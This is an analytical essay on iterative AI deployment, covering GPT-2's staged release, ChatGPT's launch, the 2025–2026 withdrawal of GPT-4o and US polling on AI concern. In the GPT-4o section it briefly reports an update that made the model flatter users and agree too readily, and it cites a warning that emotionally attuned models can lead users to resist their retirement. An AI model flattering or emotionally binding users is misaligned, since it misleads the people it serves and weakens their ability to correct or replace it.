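# Iterative deployment as gradual acclimatisation of society to advanced AI

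## What developers claim for gradual release, and how to test it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems to real users, so that the developer and society can both learn from each system before the next one arrives. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A company could instead work in secret and release a very powerful system all at once, or wait to build the next system until governments and the public had decided they wanted it. Supporters of iterative deployment say it gives people time to understand and adapt to advanced AI, while critics say it gets people used to a course that a few companies have already set.

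### The claim and its parts

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, is the fullest early statement of the case for gradual release. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it would deploy each stronger system as it built it, because a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. The company expected several benefits, some of which could occur without the others.

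Developers expect gradual release to give people time to understand what is happening. How much people understand depends on the interval between releases and on how much of a system's effect they can see from using it. People would also experience the benefits and downsides in person, which helps them judge later systems only if those systems do good and harm in similar ways. Policymakers would have time to put regulation in place, provided they can legislate faster than companies release new systems. The most ambitious expectation is that people can work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This has little point unless their answer can make a difference, whereas understanding, experience and regulation are useful even to a society with no say over whether the next system comes.

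In the same text, however, OpenAI wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, argued at greater length that stopping superintelligence (systems far more capable than even AGI) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the gains are enormous, the cost of building falls every year, and the number of builders is growing fast. They also argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

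There is a tension here, since a choice is informed only if refusal remains possible. It is not a flat contradiction, because OpenAI ruled out only stopping "forever", which leaves room for delays and limits. In the February text, OpenAI expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical junctures, partly to give society time to adapt, and it wanted public standards for when a developer should halt a training run or withdraw a model. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an agreed limit on the yearly growth of AI capability, and an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, with power to audit systems and restrict their deployment. On this view, the public may still decide the pace of development and the rules of use, but not whether advanced AI is eventually built.

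The argument from surveillance also counts against OpenAI's own proposal, though, because an authority that could track computing power and energy closely enough to enforce a speed limit would already have much of the apparatus that a halt requires. The argument also applies only to a permanent, worldwide halt. A country would not need global surveillance to refuse one product, nor would a town need it to refuse one building.

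### Informing, habituation and the power to refuse

Suppose a bar on the ground floor of a block of flats starts closing at midnight instead of eleven, and the owner plans to extend closing time to one o'clock in the spring.

After a few weeks the tenants know things they could only guess at before, such as how far the music carries. This is *informing*, exposure that gives people evidence they can use to judge whether to go on. It can reassure a tenant who expected to sleep badly, or turn a neighbour who had no objection against the noise. Now suppose the complaints die away by winter, although the noise is the same and the tenants sleep as badly as ever. This is *habituation*, a weakening of surprise or objection through familiarity alone, without new evidence that the thing is good or safe. The owner, who only counts complaints, cannot distinguish informing from habituation.

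The tenants give *consent* if they agree to the later hours beforehand, knowing what to expect, and could have refused. A licensing office that can reject the one o'clock closing holds a *veto*. For AI, a veto is the power of someone outside the developer to stop, delay or reverse a release or the building of a system. Each tenant also has *exit*, because nobody has to drink in the bar, but staying out doesn't reduce the noise. Similarly, a person who never opens a chatbot will still receive letters, job rejections and school essays that other people produced with one.

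### GPT-2, the first trial of the method

OpenAI had tried gradual release four years before it published the theory. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, which allowed it to continue any passage a user typed in. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

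In May OpenAI set out a plan for what it called *staged release*, which means releasing one system in steps, with time between them. Each step was a larger version of the model, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The version with 124 million parameters had been public since February; 355 million followed in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Acclimatisation was part of the idea from the start, since the stated purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate each stage. The company's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. A later survey of the field, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), lists "time for society to adapt" among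 the aims.

Nine months was a reasonable time to study GPT-2's social effects. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), an overview of release methods, substantial research on such effects needs several weeks, months and sometimes years. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI added that a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low for use without other checks. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every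 threat.

Very little of what was learned in those nine months depended on the public having the model. Cornell, Middlebury and two other universities studied the full-size version under agreements with the company before its public release. This was a *restricted release*, which gives a system, or its strongest features, only to selected organisations. The public stages added a record of real-world use: a tool that completes programmers' code, a website where anyone could try the model, and the absence of known abuse. These are all useful, especially the last.

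The credibility scores also show how a staged release can shift the standard of judgment, since each step is compared with the one before and will look small if there are enough steps. In August the Cornell results made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. By November the Cornell team had scored three sizes on a ten-point scale, with 6.07 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI wrote that the small increase from the August model to the full one made it more inclined to release. That is a reasonable estimate of added risk, because anyone could already have downloaded the August model and nobody could recall it. But measured from the May model, the increase is 0.84 points instead of 0.19.

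OpenAI made the decisions alone, and no outsider could delay its plan. It weighed demand, expert opinion, signs of misuse and the likelihood that others would build the same thing. In August it said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the new version could still change the plan. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI laboratories share their research, describes the arrangement as a feedback loop in which the laboratory watches how people use one version to inform how it shares the next. He found that the wider research community did not have a very central role in it. When giving researchers access conflicted with limiting the model's spread, OpenAI chose to limit the spread. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed a neutral "staged release board", which would not decide on the release but would choose who gets early access, so that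 auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report.

Other laboratories could undo the plan by releasing similar models without waiting. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported divided opinion outside the company. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, thought the staging a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of the model, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Nothing that anyone found from May onwards changed the sequence of releases. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI still published the last version to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

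### The quarrel over GPT-2 in 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, OpenAI looked back on its handling of GPT-2 with some regret. It wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single sudden moment. If so, a developer can only practise for that moment by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use, so deployment helps safety.

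Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused his former employer of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was more worried about the burden of proof, since he read OpenAI's post as treating concerns as alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

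The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The reasons OpenAI gave then were fake news, impersonation and spam, all uses of the model it had built, and it did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. But the company's later account has some basis. Jack Clark, its policy director in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever built AGI, it would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. So the release was at least partly practice, though that does not mean the caution was a mistake.

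Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that nobody knew beforehand what the full GPT-2 would do in the world, and that we know only in hindsight that it did nothing. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also credits the GPT-2 release with keeping open the option of switching the model off. This is too generous, because OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not take back the sizes that people had already downloaded.

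His condition is a good test of OpenAI's own plans. In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its approach to continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. In 2025 it said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might reduce the risks, test in closed settings, limit access to trusted users, or release what the AI had produced instead of the AI itself. That list does not include leaving the system unbuilt, and in both texts OpenAI itself judges when such changes are needed.

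### Learning in time, and adapting

Iterative deployment is an answer to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can easily change its course but do not know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but by then firms, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. By the time people understood how cars were changing cities, they had built suburbs that they could reach only by car. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, and he advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still correct after they turn out badly.

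The phrase about low stakes assumes that there is a period when systems are strong enough to show their effects but weak enough for society to change its mind. It also assumes that early systems reveal what later ones will do. OpenAI grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Changing course must also remain practical, but each release makes it harder by adding users, businesses and investors who would lose by a reversal. Control therefore becomes more difficult as knowledge accumulates, and no general argument can settle which happens faster.

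*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more clearly, as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it exists and a given range of people have access to it. The paper describes five steps by which AI causes harm: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two steps change what AI exists and who has it, while adaptation works on the other three. For example, a criminal might use AI to write personalised emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff contact details off the web. *Defence* makes the attempt fail, through training and warning tools. *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful theft, for instance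 if the company has already planted false documents among the real ones.

Bernardi and colleagues class staged release as a measure on diffusion, not as adaptation. It can allow time for avoidance, defence and remedy, but somebody has to use that time. Adaptation happens by itself to some extent, they write, but it usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen, for example, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because people learned to look. Anyone who claims that a release helped society adapt should therefore list what people did to adapt.

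The case for adaptation also lends OpenAI some support, because development gets harder to control as more organisations build advanced models. Two years after GPT-3, another firm claimed to match its performance for about a tenth of the computing cost, and 29 organisations have since trained models with more computation than GPT-3 used. But the definition of adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and how they spread, so a society could adapt very well in this sense to a technology it would have refused if given the choice.

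### Who sets the speed

Within weeks of OpenAI's 2023 statement, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection, that OpenAI was itself causing the rapid change it proposed to help society adjust to. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023), he argued that each advance by a leading company shortens the time researchers have to learn how to control AI before it becomes dangerous, even if the product is a harmless chatbot. In about a year, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. He wrote that a company that believed in gradualism would release one system, then wait until society had fully adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI, by contrast,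 had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was about to announce GPT-4.

Taken literally, his standard is too strict. No society has ever fully adapted to anything, so the rule would probably forbid any release after the first. But the complaint about the interval between releases still holds, because OpenAI's argument depends on giving society time to adapt, and its schedule left very little.

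OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, that planning in a vacuum is therefore very difficult, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This partly answers the objection, since it explains why people need real systems to learn from, but it doesn't explain why the next one should come so soon. Alexander, who had not asked the company, guessed at the missing reasons. A careful developer with a lead over its rivals might do better to keep that lead for now and slow down later, when the systems are dangerous enough for research on them to be most valuable. Rapid progress now might use up the easy improvements in software, so that later progress would depend on buying computers, which is slow and visible. Or an early scare might give governments more years to respond. Alexander doubted all of this because rivals had caught up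 with each lead within months, safety researchers already had enough to do with existing models, and every version of the plan depends on companies and governments behaving well at the last moment.

How far he is right depends on what would have happened without OpenAI, and the evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. More than five groups replicated the model within six months, which suggests that no single developer controls the pace. But they were replicating something that OpenAI had just announced and described in a technical paper. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that ChatGPT's most important effect was to set off spending on language models across the industry. If so, a release shows people the technology but also brings forward the next version they will have to get used to.

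### Four questions

General arguments do not settle whether exposure informs a choice or wears down resistance to one already made. Particular cases can, and the same questions fit a chatbot, a data centre or a road toll:

1. *What did people learn that they could not have learned otherwise?* Results that private testing had already produced, or could have, do not count in favour of public exposure.
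2. *Whom did the company (or the authority) ask outside its own ranks, and about what?* Asking people how a chatbot should behave is a different thing from asking them whether to release it.
3. *Who could have stopped or reversed the step, and at what cost?* A power that exists in law may still be too expensive to use once millions of people rely on the thing.
4. *What changed in the next step because of the response?* A developer may repair a product's faults and still keep to its timetable. If it would have taken the same next step whatever people said or did, their experience informed them but decided nothing.

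## ChatGPT from research preview to daily habit, 2022–2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary conversation, on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the free release a "research preview" and explained it partly under the heading "Iterative deployment". The reasons it gave all concerned the product. It said that lessons from earlier models had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful answers, and that users' feedback would help it find remaining faults. OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit.

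The post did not mention giving society time to adapt. That explanation came later, in 2023, when TIME attributed the release to Altman's belief that people can cope with ever more powerful AI as long as the releases are safe and incremental.

### A launch that few people noticed

Few people inside OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Brockman later told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very keen on it or thought it really useful (Willison, 2025).

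The board of directors apparently did not know either. OpenAI was then controlled by this non-profit board, which was supposed to supervise Altman on behalf of the company's mission. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). According to the Daily Journal, she repeated this in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither witness is neutral, since Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

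Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal and return, defended him. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they said that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had come out eight months earlier, that ChatGPT was only a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its success. This is a plausible excuse for not telling the board. But if it is right, ChatGPT cannot have been a planned exercise in preparing society, because OpenAI did not expect society to notice it. The directors at the time of the launch had the authority to stop it but no chance to consider it, and no law required OpenAI to ask anyone else.

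OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the timing. The Atlantic reported that rumours had spread inside the company that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was building a chatbot, and that managers gave staff a few weeks to release one. Managers also wanted data on how people talked to the system to help develop GPT-4. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and released it in March 2023. The public's response to ChatGPT could therefore influence how OpenAI adjusted GPT-4, but not the decision to build it.

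Money became more important as the audience grew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT's mobile apps were bringing in an estimated $20.3 million a month by May 2024. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI wanted to be people's "personal AI subscription". A company can sincerely want both to prepare the public and to sell it something, but the two aims conflict over timing, because a company hurrying to launch before a rival is not waiting to see whether society is ready.

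### What people learned, and Sutskever's argument for showing AI

The best argument that ChatGPT informed people is that the wider public paid little attention to language models in the eight months before its launch, even though developers could already use GPT-3.5 and researchers had written about such models for years. Then OpenAI put a closely related model behind a free chat window, and within days people were arguing about what it meant for schools and jobs. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI's staff could try the system before the launch and still misjudged how much people would want it, so private testing had not answered that question.

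People also learned about ChatGPT's weaknesses by using it. OpenAI had warned in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", but readers might skim past that warning. A plumber who asked it about boilers could spot a confidently stated mistake within minutes.

Altman told a16z that before ChatGPT, people said AGI was not happening or that they did not care, and that afterwards "all of a sudden they really cared". He concluded that society and technology have to develop together, and that a company can't "just drop the thing at the end".

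Ilya Sutskever developed the same idea in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever had left OpenAI the year before and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to work on superintelligence without selling weaker products first. He was therefore arguing partly against his own business plan, and he said his change of mind might alter it.

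He argued that the whole problem of AGI is its power. He said people have to prepare for that power before the systems exist but find it very hard to imagine, just as a young person can talk about being old and frail without grasping what it is like. An essay predicting what AI will do may be interesting, he said, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". He thought that most people who work on AI could not imagine its future either, so developers have to show it. He now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He predicted that as AI became more visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, competing companies would start to cooperate on safety, and the companies would become much more "paranoid".

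Patel also argued, as OpenAI had in March 2025, that developers make systems safer by learning from how people use them, and gave aircraft and the Linux operating system as examples. This argument would justify gradual release even if the public learned nothing from it.

Sutskever's argument has a gap, because seeing current AI does not show people what future AI will be like. He partly conceded this, saying that current systems make so many mistakes that even the people who build them do not feel their power. He described asking a coding assistant to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second bug and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Someone who learns about AI from such an assistant may conclude that it is clumsy and harmless, which could be badly wrong about later systems. ChatGPT had been public for three years by then, and Sutskever still thought hardly anyone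 could picture what was coming. But he could reply that people would picture it even less well without ChatGPT, and that they will learn more as the systems improve.

### Did visible power make governments act?

Events in 2023 provide an early test of his prediction. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, who proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. TIME reported that within months of ChatGPT's release, the American and British governments had announced new AI initiatives and the G7 had announced a plan to coordinate on rules.

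The European Union was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT launched. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. On 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, the member states agreed on a text that covered general-purpose AI. Their officials had drafted it before the launch. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and the final law, adopted in 2024, includes such duties along with a power to restrict a model. ChatGPT probably made these rules stricter.

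So the public and governments did want to act, as Sutskever would have expected, and people who had ignored AI for years now had opinions on it. It is hard to say how much of this was due to ChatGPT and how much to GPT-4. Many of the researchers who signed the letter had worried about AI long before either came out, but most of the politicians they were trying to reach had not.

The response had much less effect on what the companies did next. No leading laboratory adopted the pause, and the laws came too late to affect GPT-4. Altman told TIME that OpenAI's responsibility was to explain what it thought was happening and "to put technology out into the world so people can see it", while institutions and civil society should work out what society wants. This gives the public a part in the discussion, but the company still decides when to release new technology.

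### Wonders become routine

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman also wrote of digital intelligence that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it". He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. He observed that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they wonder when it will write a novel.

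Altman told a16z a similar story about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People had long treated it as the most important test of AI. Then AI passed the popular version, "the world freaked out for like a week, two weeks", and everything went on as before. He expected the same to happen when AI began to make scientific discoveries.

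These remarks show that, in Altman's view, surprise fades. They are weaker evidence of habituation, because people may have reasonably calmed down after learning that a machine can pass for a person in conversation without seriously disrupting daily life. People can also expect more from AI and still oppose it. American polls found more worry about AI in 2025 than in 2021, although far more people were using it. Altman also has an interest in describing public reaction as brief and harmless, because he wants to sell the next system.

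Sutskever noticed the same thing but explained it differently. When Patel remarked on how normal it felt for the world to invest 1% of its output in AI, Sutskever replied, "We get used to things pretty fast", but added that most people saw the investment as just an incomprehensible sum in the news. He expected them to feel AI's effects very strongly once it spread through the economy. On this view, people have become used to announcements about AI but have yet to respond to AI itself.

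Even so, fading surprise is a problem for his argument, which relies on people being struck by what they see. If alarm lasts two weeks, it will fade before a parliament can schedule a hearing. And ChatGPT may no longer show people much. Altman told a16z that most of the world still thinks about AI in terms of what ChatGPT can do. Programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, think those people "have no idea what's going on", he said, and a few scientists think the same about the programmers. He also said that the models were already very good at basic conversation. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and birthday messages will therefore hardly notice a much stronger model. By Altman's account, hundreds of millions of people had become familiar with a product without finding out what the technology could do.

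OpenAI's investments also ran ahead of public experience. In the same interview, Altman described a "very aggressive infrastructure bet" on computing. He said that OpenAI would not build on that scale if it had only the present models, but could do so because it gets to see a year or two ahead. Investors and suppliers were committing money to systems that the public had not yet tried.

*The Gentle Singularity* also has the technology arriving before the public discussion of it. The essay opens with the claim that "We are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Near the end, Altman writes that society has to decide on broad limits for how people use AI, and that the sooner the world can "start a conversation" about them, the better. In 2023 OpenAI had hoped that people would work out what they wanted while the stakes were low, but Altman's essay,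 written two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, treats that discussion as still to begin.

### Growth and the limits of exit

According to a16z, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion. Most of these people chose to use a useful product, usually a free one, and many would be annoyed to lose it. But nobody asked them whether OpenAI should build the next system, so the numbers don't measure support for that. Some also use ChatGPT because others do. A student whose classmates all write with it may wish that none of them had it and still prefer not to be the only one without.

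People who choose not to open a ChatGPT account still encounter AI in products they already use. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above many search results in the United States, with no setting to switch them off entirely. In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to household subscriptions for Word and Excel in most countries and raised the price. Existing subscribers could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot, but Australia's competition regulator took Microsoft to court that October, alleging that the company had not properly told some 2.7 million customers that this plan existed.

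Employers can make AI even harder to refuse. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now "a baseline expectation". Shopify would consider AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

People who opt out of ChatGPT can also still be affected by other people's use of it. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories because it had received hundreds of machine-written ones. Writers who had never used ChatGPT could not submit their work there until the magazine reopened.

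Users can leave ChatGPT for similar chatbots from Google and Anthropic, which gives them some power over OpenAI as a business. They have much less power over the development of AI, because a customer who switches is still funding a company in the race to build it. Dissatisfied users can also stay and complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", as some ChatGPT users did in August 2025.

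### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Many users liked its warm, talkative manner, sometimes too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the model menu for most users. During the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Altman acknowledged their complaints and brought the model back as an option (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*), but only for paying users.

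The restored service was also less predictable. In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February. This time it gave users notice and did not reverse the decision.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But most users do not pay and so could not have chosen it. Based on the 800 million weekly users of the previous October, 0.1% could also be as many as 800,000 people.

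Two studies have examined what the protesters wanted. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found that posts complaining of losing a choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights or consent (27.7% compared with 14.9%). The share was about half among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Grief over a lost companion did not follow this pattern.

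This suggests that people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the loss itself. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, the strongest result depends on 31 posts, and people who write that a company "forced" something on them are likely to use the language of rights anyway. Lai therefore reports an association and does not claim causation.

Wu gathered a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. The categories overlap. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 2.3% were mainly about what to use instead. Wu sorted the posts with the help of GPT-4o mini, a smaller, related model. People who post under a protest hashtag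 do not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Wu's daily counts also show that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, above its level in August 2025, yet only the August protest succeeded. By February, OpenAI had had six months to improve GPT-5's successors and move people over to them, and it could point to how few people still used GPT-4o. In effect it had withdrawn GPT-4o in stages, just as it had released GPT-2. The sudden first attempt provoked a revolt, but by the second, most people had stopped using the model. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% doesn't show whether they had found something better or had only got used to its absence.

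Still, the users of GPT-4o achieved more in a few days than the signatories of the pause letter did in six months. The users knew what they had lost, many were paying customers, and the company could satisfy them by restoring a menu option. The signatories were asking several competing companies to give up something valuable, and most could not put pressure on them by cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o had also been available for fifteen months, so its users benefited from the status quo effect, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is already in place. In November 2022 the status quo was a world without ChatGPT, but hardly anyone knew it was about to change, so nobody could organise to defend it.

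OpenAI made both decisions about GPT-4o itself, and it gave way only while doing so was cheap and kept customers, so the comparison does not show that users have a veto. The protesters won continued access to an AI system, which is what OpenAI sells. People who want less AI, or want it later, have no comparable way to pressure the company.

Their success could make a harmful system harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest came more from grief at losing an attachment than from a rational judgment about what GPT-4o could do. It also cites one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. The grief explanation is unfair to people who had built their work around GPT-4o, but the researcher's worry is reasonable. Altman told a16z that flattery was easy to remove from ChatGPT, but that many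 users wanted it back.

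## Polls on AI as its use spread, 2021–2026

Repeated polls since 2021 bear on Altman's claim that the public soon gets used to each new AI system. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and by February 2026 44% of American adults used it. If familiarity alone reduces objections, concern should have fallen as use spread, regardless of the news. If exposure instead informs people, their opinions should follow events and could harden as they learn more.

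The spread of AI use is only a rough natural experiment, because no similar country went without chatbots and people read more about AI in the same years they began to use it. Changing a question's wording can also shift the answers more than a year of events does, so the most useful surveys repeat the same question.

### Concern in the United States

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of six surveys. The 2021 survey used slightly different wording, so December 2022 is the safer starting point. That month, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026,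 has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so these later differences are too small to show a change in opinion.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers the spread of AI with Pew's figures on ChatGPT, the latest from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Gallup and Bentley University ask in a joint survey whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives results for young adults in each year since 2023.

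| Year | Gottfried and colleagues: adults who use ChatGPT | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center: more excited than concerned | Gallup: ages 18–29 who think AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | – | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% | 30% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% | 27% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% | 36% |
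| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% | 47% |

Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026, so part of the last rise in use may come from the wording.

The jump in concern came in the months of GPT-4's release, the pause letter and Altman's Senate hearing, when fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT, so much of it probably came from what people heard about AI rather than from using it. Over the next three years, the share using ChatGPT more than doubled and concern hardly moved. This counts against simple habituation, which predicts a fall. But it doesn't prove that people were learning from experience, because overall concern can stay flat while some people become calmer and a similar number become more worried.

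In Gallup's polls of all adults, Americans rated AI as more capable in 2026 than in 2023 but were about as likely to think it did more harm than good. The share who saw more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, which fits habituation, but rose to 39% in 2026, although more people than in 2024 said they knew about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice.

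The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a sharper shift toward pessimism. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more harm is higher than in Gallup's survey partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

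Pew's main figure barely changed in the same year, perhaps because Pew asks how people feel about AI while the other two pollsters ask them to judge it. But the share of adults who told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

It is less clear that people learned this by using AI. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Hardly anyone can check that prediction by using a chatbot for a few months, so the public's fears about jobs, at least, may come from the people who build the technology.

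Young adults are the hardest group to reconcile with the habituation hypothesis, because familiarity with AI has not made them view it more favourably. Gottfried and colleagues report that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. They also found that the youngest adults are the most pessimistic, with 48% of those under 30 expecting AI to harm society. Gallup found that the share of young adults who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026. Young adults may have reasons for this other than their experience with chatbots, such as looking for a first job.

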